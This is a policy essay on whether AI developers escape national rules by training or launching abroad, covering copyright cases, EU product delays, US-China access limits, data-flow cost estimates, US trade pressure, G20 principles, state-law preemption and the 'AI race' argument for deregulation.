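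Whether a company can avoid a national rule by moving depends largely on whether the rule applies where it makes its product or where it sells it. A car maker can escape a limit on factory smoke by moving the factory, but it cannot escape a limit on exhaust fumes in countries where it sells cars. Copyright law is mostly like the smoke limit, because it covers copying within a country's borders. The GDPR and the AI Act are more like the exhaust limit, because they cover companies that serve people in the European Union from abroad.

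Even a rule of the second kind spreads only if making separate versions of a product is expensive. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook had just moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one so that the GDPR would not cover them.

### Getty Images and training outside Britain

Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued the London company Stability AI for using 12 million of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. Stability did not deny copying pictures from Getty's library, but argued that none of the copying took place in Britain, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. Getty had some reason to doubt this because part of Stability's staff worked in Britain,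 but the company's records were not detailed enough to show where the work had been done. At the trial in June 2025, Stability's witnesses testified that all training had run on cloud servers abroad, and Getty then dropped its claim over the training.

Getty could still rely on the British law against importing an "infringing copy". An article made abroad counts as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because people in Britain could download it. On 4 November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court accepted that software could be an article in this sense, but held that the model was not an infringing copy because it does not "store or reproduce" Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow point on trademarks, because some generated images carried its watermark.

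The court therefore never decided whether training without a licence infringes British copyright. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can train their models abroad, beyond the reach of British copyright law.

Smith allowed Getty to appeal the ruling on imported models but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), had Getty won this point, every generative model trained on unlicensed works could have infringed copyright when someone downloaded it in Britain. British copyright law would then apply to imported models wherever they were trained. A company that keeps its model on American servers and offers it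 through a website might still avoid liability, because its British users download nothing.

Nothing reported from the trial suggests that Stability trained abroad to avoid British copyright law. It rented computers from Amazon, as many start-ups do. It still faces a lawsuit from Getty in the United States, where it may have to show that the training was fair use.

Training a model abroad gives less protection against claims over what it produces. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable if answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The AI Act's introductory notes also extend the duty to respect copyright owners' opt-outs to models trained outside the EU. These notes guide courts but are not themselves binding, so the reach of the duty is uncertain.

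### Whether Japan and Singapore attracted developers

Japan and Singapore have some of the most permissive copyright laws for AI training:

| | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2019 | November 2021 |
| What a company may do | use works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve people enjoying them | copy works to analyse them by computer |
| Commercial training | allowed | allowed |
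| Can the owner opt out? | the law provides no opt-out | no, and a contract cannot exclude the exception |
| Main limit | the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests | the company must have lawful access to the work |

Loose copyright law has not been enough to make Japan and Singapore major centres for training AI models. OpenAI opened offices in Tokyo and Singapore in 2024, and Anthropic opened one in Tokyo in 2025, but these offices mainly serve customers. American companies still train their leading models mostly in the United States, where the law is less certain but chips, electricity and capital are easier to obtain.

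Singapore shows how much electricity matters. From 2019 until early 2022 its government restricted new data centres because they used so much power, so when the copyright exception took effect, companies could hardly build any data centres there to make use of it. In 2024 the country's data centres had a combined capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly what Anthropic planned for Australia alone.

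Copyright may still matter. Japan and Singapore might have attracted even less training without their copyright exceptions, and American developers had little reason to leave while they could rely on fair use. So far the evidence supports only part of the race-to-the-bottom theory. Developers can avoid strict copyright law by training abroad, and governments worry about losing investment, as the Australian debate shows. But the countries with the loosest laws have not become the main places to train.

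### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have another choice when rules differ, which is to leave a market out. American companies have done this several times with AI products in the EU:

| Product | What happened in the EU | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | left out when Google expanded to 180 countries in May 2023; arrived in July 2023 | it wanted to consult regulators first |
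| Meta AI, an assistant | postponed in June 2024; arrived in March 2025 with fewer features | the Irish regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts, and without them the product would be second-rate |
| Meta's Llama models that also handle images | withheld from July 2024 | European regulation was "unpredictable" |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | postponed in June 2024; arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch | the Digital Markets Act could force it to weaken privacy and security |

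The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, requires them, among other things, to open parts of their products to competitors. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's decision to delay its AI features in the EU as an admission that they would shut competitors out. Steve Forbes, in *Europe’s attacks on US tech firms must stop*, complains that European laws force American companies to delay products or remove features. The delays are real, but a company's explanation for a delay can also serve its campaign against the law.

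European users lose the most when models are unavailable, along with businesses that wanted to build on them. Sometimes they also benefit from the delay. The Irish regulator held up Bard because Google had not explained how it would protect people's data, and the version released in Europe gave users more information and control. The companies lose sales too, which explains why most of these delays ended within a year.

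### American models in China

The division between the United States and China is deeper, and both sides maintain it. OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who reached its models by other routes. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, because Chinese law could compel them to share data or help the intelligence services. An American company entering the Chinese market would have to enforce China's political content rules. Apple, which sells many iPhones there, turned to Alibaba's models instead, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025.

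Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* notes that no lasting American law stops Anthropic and others from serving Chinese customers. In June 2026, however, the US government briefly barred all foreigners, including European allies, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. At the end of August, a social media account linked to Chinese state television criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models.

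Chinese users and businesses lose access to some of the best models, while American companies lose a very large market. Chinese developers benefit from less competition at home, but they have to find other ways to learn from American models, such as distilling them through false accounts. Rivalry between states is a direct cause here, since Anthropic's reason concerns the Chinese state. Neither theory describes the outcome well. Users in different places get different products, and companies have neither adopted the strictest rules worldwide nor moved to the country with the loosest ones.

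### Models that describe the world differently

Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026), a brief by a Moroccan think tank, argues that such division could affect what people believe. The argument has four steps:

1. Countries control data for different reasons, such as privacy in the EU and political control in China.
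2. Over time, this produces separate and partly contradictory bodies of data.
3. Models trained on them give conflicting answers.
4. Governments, companies and citizens rely on these answers, so they trust other countries less and find conflicts harder to resolve.

Some evidence supports the third step. In 2024 Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University asked a range of language models to describe well-known political figures in English and Chinese. The models' judgements varied with the language of the question and with whether a Western company had built the model.

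The second step is weaker, because leading developers in both countries train on much of the same material. DeepSeek, for instance, took far more English books than Chinese ones from Anna's Archive. When a Chinese model avoids a question about the Communist Party, the more likely cause is China's rules on what models may say, which developers enforce after the main training. European privacy law removes some personal details from training data, but there is no obvious reason that this would give a model a European view of history. Conflicting answers are a realistic danger, but letting data move freely would not remove it while governments still control what models may say.

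### What data rules cost the world economy

*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of what divided data rules would cost. It was published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the WTO, which oversees world trade. The report simulates four changes in the rules on sending data abroad. Under "safeguards", data may leave a country if they remain protected, as under the GDPR. Under "restrictions", each transfer needs individual approval.

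| Scenario | Trade costs | Buyers' willingness to pay | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country has rules on data flows | −2.31% | −3.35% | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Every country uses safeguards | −1.54% | +1.50% | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Rival blocs restrict data flows to each other | +1.40% | −0.79% | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| Every country restricts data flows | +6.90% | −3.46% | −8.45% | −4.53% |

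The economists first used trade statistics to estimate how much stricter rules raise the cost of exporting. Moving from safeguards to restrictions adds about 1.6% for computer equipment but 12% for data and information services. They then estimated how much more people buy when they trust a seller to protect their data, and used both estimates in a model of the world economy based on 2017 data.

In the first scenario, trade becomes cheaper, but the loss of buyers' trust outweighs the savings, so output falls. This suggests that a complete race to the bottom in data protection would make the world poorer. Countries do best when they converge on safeguards. That outcome resembles a mild Brussels effect, though the scenario also includes safeguards looser than Europe's. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries would gain most, about 4% to 5% of GDP.

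If rival blocs restricted each other, high-income countries would lose 0.9% of GDP and upper-middle-income countries 1.2%. Lower-middle-income countries would gain 0.2%, because many of them belong to neither bloc and could trade with both.

The evidence for the trust effect is thin. It comes from an online survey of 85 firms, about a third of which did not know what the rules cost or brought in. If the firms overestimated the benefits of trust by a factor of two, having no rules could produce a gain instead of a loss. The OECD and WTO present the scenarios as hypothetical and warn against relying on the exact numbers. The model also leaves out the advantages companies gain from size or from having many users. Some governments cite these advantages when they restrict data to build up a domestic industry.

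These figures do not measure the effect of different copyright or AI laws. The closest evidence on AI that the OECD and WTO cite is a 2023 paper by Sun and Trefler, who found that adopting AI increased a digital service's foreign users tenfold. The effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows.

### Why small firms pay more

Firms' answers in the same survey suggested that about half the cost of complying with data-transfer rules is fixed, meaning that it does not grow with sales. If following another country's rules costs €200,000 a year in lawyers and software, a start-up with sales of €2 million spends 10% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with sales of €2 billion spends 0.01%. The large company can treat this as an ordinary expense, but the start-up may decide not to enter the country.

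In 2022 the economists Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had reduced profits by about 8% at companies serving European customers. Small technology firms lost almost twice as much, while the largest technology companies were hardly affected. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new releases fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have depended on misusing data, so losing them may not have harmed the public.

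The survey also supports one premise of the Brussels effect. About 70% of firms said it would be costly to separate their data by type or place of origin. These firms may find it cheaper to handle all their data under the strictest rule. Facebook's transfer of 1.5 billion users suggests that larger companies can more easily afford separate systems, so the Brussels effect may be weakest for the companies that hold the most data.

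### American trade threats

The United States has tried to change other countries' digital rules directly. Its main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs and other penalties if the government finds that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and harms American commerce.

In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose higher tariffs and chip export limits on countries that tax or regulate American technology companies, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*. He accused the EU of giving China's largest technology companies a "complete pass". That December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the AI developer Mistral among the companies the Representative named. In June 2026 Trump threatened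 a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

The EU continued to enforce its rules, fining Google €890 million on 23 July 2026 over its app store and search engine. The next day, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, said the EU's penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff, as CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports.

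Defenders of this pressure argue that years of talks with Brussels have achieved nothing. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends investigating the Digital Markets Act if the current dialogue fails too. Most of the companies the Act covers are American, so the charge of discrimination has some basis. But the Act selects companies by size. It also covers China's ByteDance, so Trump's claim that Chinese companies get a complete pass is wrong.

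The threats may matter most outside Europe. CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* reports that the Trade Representative also warned that the United States would treat other countries the same way if they pursued an "EU-style strategy". South Korea has already promised not to use such laws to discriminate against American companies. In *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026), Trade Representative Jamieson Greer describes holding Korea's "feet to the fire" over that promise. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

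Bradford's theory also covers governments that copy European laws, and American pressure discourages them from doing so. Rules can therefore weaken even if no company moves abroad, unlike in the usual account of a race to the bottom. Most of these disputes concern taxes and competition law, and the American government would probably defend its largest companies even without a Chinese rival. China comes up mainly in complaints about unequal treatment.

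### The G20 meeting in Chapel Hill

Washington also tried persuasion when it hosted technology ministers from the G20, a group of major economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged them to adopt fair use so that AI companies could train on creators' work, while finding a way to "protect artists". He did not explain how, according to The Straits Times' *US urges G-20 countries to allow AI training on creators’ work*. Six weeks earlier, in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer had described European demands on Google's Android and search services as "intellectual property theft". Opening a product to competitors differs from training AI on a novel, but both involve taking something valuable from an unwilling owner.

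All G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed a set of American proposals. News agencies reported that members would aim to avoid new rules specifically for AI. G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) is softer. Members "aim to" focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and they keep sovereignty over their own rules. Business Standard reports that the principles also urge countries not to create new regulators for AI, but the text contains no such sentence. The principles are not binding, and G20 leaders are due to consider them in December at Trump's golf club in Florida.

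China could therefore sign without changing its chatbot regulation or its training-data standard, and the EU could sign without repealing the AI Act. Both can argue that AI raises novel considerations. The previous G20 declaration was adopted in Johannesburg in November 2025 without the United States. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, it linked AI to development and called for trustworthy data governance. The change within a year probably reflects who hosted the meeting more than a new consensus.

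Rivalry with China may have given Washington a stronger reason to seek this agreement. According to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that increasingly capable Chinese open-weight models had made it more urgent to keep other countries within the American "tech ecosystem". American companies also wanted lighter rules for ordinary business reasons, though they did not all ask for the same thing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for safety tests.

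Lutnick did not get what he had asked for on copyright. The G20 ministers' joint statement does not mention fair use. They recognised both "prior and express consent" and exceptions to copyright as ways some members balance the interests of creators and innovators, and left each country to decide through its own legal process how these apply to AI.

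## Does relaxing the rules help a country lead?

The US government urged other countries to avoid new AI rules while trying to stop American states from making them. In both cases, it argued that American companies cannot win the AI race if regulation slows them down. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as winning first and dealing with the problems later.

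Those who favor relaxing the rules have a serious case. A government can suspend a rule and restore it later, but the country may never regain a lost lead. If China led, Americans might have to use AI built to Chinese standards and face an adversary with better weapons. The United States would then have lost its lead because of its strict rules, and badly made AI would still exist.

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. WBOI's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development in September 2026 because "we will lose our edge to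 China". In the same article, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry-backed Chamber of Progress, complained that China treats AI as an "existential race to win" while the United States takes it less seriously.

### The campaign against state AI laws

President Trump made this argument official policy in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that to win the race, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He objected that state laws create 50 different sets of rules, force "ideological bias" into models, and sometimes regulate business beyond the state's borders. He called for a national law that would override conflicting state laws but leave certain subjects, including child safety, to the states.

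The order was one of several attempts. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

| Attempt | What it would do | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, passed by the House in May 2025 | stop states from regulating AI | the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
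| Executive order, December 2025 | have the Justice Department challenge state laws, and withhold some broadband money | the department joined a suit against Colorado, which changed its law before any ruling |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | override state laws on how developers build models, for three years | not law |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, proposed in July 2026 | declare that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict | still a proposal |
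| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | stop states from adding certain duties for developers of the largest models | a sponsor is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

The three-year override would have directly affected copyright owners. According to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft with her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte, the override would have covered a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

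Colorado's law was the only one Trump named in the order. It required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department soon joined the case. The law firm Proskauer (2026) believes this was the first time since the order that the government had tried to strike down a state AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks objected to making models "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", meaning diversity policies. His objection does not depend on competition with China.

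In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. The lawsuits probably helped bring it about, but Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024, according to National Law Review.

In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May although the technology industry had asked for a veto. The administration has had more success pressuring individual states than passing legislation. No federal law overriding state AI laws had been enacted by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's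 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress is now less likely to override state AI laws. Governors of both parties asked it on 22 November to preserve the states' power to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without Obernolte.

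Companies would dislike 50 sets of state rules even if they had no foreign competitors, but that complaint supports uniform rules, which need not be loose. At a debate on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the debate that overriding state laws was not an end in itself and that the industry wanted a consistent national approach. In March, however, he had warned against a national law that was "overly restrictive".

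### How long a lead lasts

Abiri identifies three premises behind the case for looser rules: that a lead lasts, that rules noticeably slow developers, and that the gain in speed outweighs the harm. The case also depends on a fourth premise, that the rival will not relax its own rules in response. If the rival does relax them, both countries may lose protection without either gaining a lead, as in the two-country game.

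To test the first premise, Abiri cites a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from about nine to two percent in the thirteen months to February 2025. Later measurements disagree:

| Who measured | What they compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | best models | 2.7% in March 2026 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks | 15% in early 2026, 9% in May, 3% in September |
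| NIST, the US standards institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models | about 8 months in April 2026 |
| Epoch AI, a research group | an index of model capabilities | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Business Today (2026) quotes the Stanford report as concluding that the gap has "effectively closed". The Bloomberg figures come from The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), and Inc. Russia reports the NIST result.

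In September, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's scored 83.4, a difference of about 3%. When leading models have similar scores, a small difference in points can still represent months of work. The percentages also depend heavily on individual releases, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. The estimates in months are therefore a better guide to how long China takes to catch up. The gap may now be widening again, according to Tom's Hardware.

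According to Abiri, leads shrink because methods become cheaper, researchers change jobs and countries, and many developers publish their models. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model of a given quality fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. Chinese developers can also distil American models. The American lead has shrunk even though American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out state spending, which matters more in China.

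Abiri is right that no single model keeps its advantage for long, but a country can stay ahead by releasing a better model before its rival catches up with the last one. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, in data that run at least to the end of 2025. Stanford's researchers think the two countries have traded the lead, so the answer depends on the measure. If Epoch AI is right, the United States has held a narrow lead for years, and defenders of looser rules have to show that regulation would end it.

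### What rules cost in money and time

The known costs of copyright are small compared with what companies spend on AI. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is about 0.5% of that $285.9 billion. The $100 million that Meta considered spending on licences was less than 0.4% of its roughly $28 billion in capital spending in 2023.

Licensing everything would cost much more. If a developer paid the settlement price of $3,000 for each of seven million books, roughly the number of copies Anthropic downloaded, the bill would be $21 billion. That is about 7% of a year's American private investment in AI, and it would cover only one company's use of books, without any news, music or web pages. The settlement price was compensation for piracy, but it is not far from market prices. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins reportedly agreed a three-year licence with a technology company at $5,000 per title.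 The defenders are right that small costs can add up, though no developer needs every book, and a bulk licence would probably be much cheaper per title.

The best-known estimate of what state AI laws cost comes from the chief economist of CCIA, a technology industry group. He calculated that overriding them would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Nearly the whole figure therefore depends on the disputed assumption that state laws slow adoption considerably.

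Many of the duties now under discussion would fall on companies that can easily afford them. Both the FRONTIER Act and Fiefia's bill in Utah cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a training run of that size costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Writing a safety plan adds little to that cost. Schruers argues that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses, which is a good reason to harmonise the rules or exempt small businesses from them, but not to abolish the rules.

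Delay can matter more than money. Abiri cites Baidu's ERNIE Bot, which waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment in 2023, to show that China does regulate AI. The example also supports his opponents, because six months is almost as long as the average gap between the two countries. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the regulator had standardised the paperwork. The delay came largely from a new and unclear procedure, which a government can fix without dropping the assessment.

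Even a slight slowdown could matter if it continued for years. Suppose the United States leads by seven months, both countries progress at the same speed, and new rules slow American progress by a fraction f. The lead disappears after 7/f months. With a slowdown of 5%, that takes 140 months, or almost 12 years. With a slowdown of 20%, it takes 35 months. The lead would probably shrink more slowly than this, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, which would be improving more slowly too.

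### Whether clear rules help investment

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed up innovation. His best example is the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The investment figure overstates the sandbox's effect, because the regulator admits promising firms that might have raised more money anyway. A separate study found a more plausible 15% increase in funding.

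He also cites the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress first let it charge companies fees, to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. The agency still required reviews, but fixed deadlines and more staff made them faster.

Some of Abiri's other examples are weaker. He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. IBM cut the time it needs to clear data from other companies by 58% after adopting common standards on where data come from, but no law required it to adopt them. Abiri also acknowledges a clear counterexample in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of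 small banks reported higher compliance costs.

The evidence therefore does not show that regulation generally helps or hurts investment. A developer may welcome a fixed licence fee or a test with a deadline, since uncertainty about lawsuits also costs money. Anthropic asked Australia for "clarity" on copyright for a similar reason. But a company may prefer an unclear rule if it expects the clear one to be expensive. Researchers also cannot predict the effects of a ban from a study of fast-track approval.

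### Who bears the harm

The third premise requires comparing gains with harms, and the result differs between copyright and safety. If the United States relaxed copyright, authors would lose income and control, while any gain from a stronger AI industry would be spread across the country. A government may think this worthwhile. But if the gain is as large as the defenders say, the country could use part of it to compensate the authors and keep the rest, so the need to win does not explain why authors should bear the loss.

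Weaker privacy can harm national security as well as individuals. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, reports the argument that a federal privacy law would protect Americans' data better than a ban on TikTok. Without such a law, the Chinese government can buy much of the same information from data brokers.

Abiri's main argument is about safety rules. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, then to help people make biological weapons, and eventually to leave AI systems under nobody's control. These harms would also affect the country that relaxed its rules. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the next five years. The experts ranked competitive dynamics, in which companies or states rush out unsafe AI to gain an advantage, among the five most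 severe of 24 risks. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 16.6%. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so the figure includes outcomes without mass death. With practical safeguards in place, the experts put the chance at 10% or less.

Abiri's position has a difficulty. If dangerous capabilities spread to foreign developers within months, American safety rules cannot keep them out of the world for long. Rules would have to work regardless of who built the model. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA, for example, can stop a would-be attacker whether they use a Chinese or an American model, and they don't slow AI developers.

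The defenders' best reply is that even a short lead may be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose AI lets the leading country do research ten times as fast. With a seven-month lead, it would make almost six years' worth of progress at the old speed before its rival reached the same starting point. A delay of a few months could then matter a great deal. But this argument applies mainly to rules that slow work on the most advanced models. It does not justify repealing Colorado's law, which concerned discrimination in decisions about jobs and loans. A badly tested system would also be most dangerous when AI is speeding up research in this way.

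### Whether rivals relax their rules in response

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, China already had binding rules on chatbots, including the security assessment that delayed Baidu. American officials still often point to China's supposed lack of rules. At the time of the release, Sacks wrote that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". If China had no rules, it would have none to relax, and the fourth premise would be true automatically.

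There is little evidence that China has loosened its rules because the United States did. China softened its draft regulation on generative AI in July 2023, a year and a half before Trump returned to office. It added its detailed standard for training data after American deregulation had begun. Chinese officials may have had American competitors in mind in 2023, but they were not responding to weaker American rules.

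America's allies have responded more visibly. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed an AI bill to align with the Trump administration. Mario Draghi compared Europe's data rules with American and Chinese conditions when he called for reform. The fourth premise has therefore held so far for the race with China. But American companies' advantage over European ones shrinks as Europe loosens its rules too, and people in both places end up with less protection.

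Predictions about a rival's leniency can also go wrong. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, warned in 2019 that Chinese technology companies were "not going to be broken up". China did not break them up, but within a few years it fined Alibaba and Tencent under its competition law, as the AI Now Institute notes. If Congress had spared Facebook to help it compete with Chinese companies, it would have misjudged how China treats those companies.

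### The dispute over the race itself

Some researchers question whether there is a race. In *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, argued that military AI does not fit the usual definition of an arms race, in which rivals rapidly increase their spending on weapons. He still worried that countries that believed they were in one would skip testing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge challenged the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Neither argument rules out commercial rivalry or competition over particular weapons.

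The AI Now Institute is more concerned with who benefits from talk of a race. It describes how such talk grew from an occasional remark into an established argument against competition and privacy law. In his notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, twelve former security officials signed a letter against new competition laws, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Congress should know about these ties when it weighs the officials' judgement, though the ties do not make the officials wrong. The institute's account dates from about 2023, and the American and Chinese governments have since spoken more openly about winning.

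Talk of a race may create the pressure it describes, but this is harder to establish. In theory it can, because in a trust dilemma even a mistaken belief that a rival will relax its rules gives a country reason to relax its own. American politicians do behave as if this mattered, since Johnson and Sacks both justified weaker oversight by what China would supposedly do. The effect on China is less clear, because Beijing has had both American speeches and chip controls to react to.

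Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that the United States can slow down AI development only by as much as it is ahead, and should therefore widen its lead first. This argument at least allows for slowing down, unlike a general call for deregulation. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is winning, such as its other strengths in technology, even when its models are months behind. Unless someone names a sufficient lead in advance, a government can always say that it is not yet far enough ahead to regulate.
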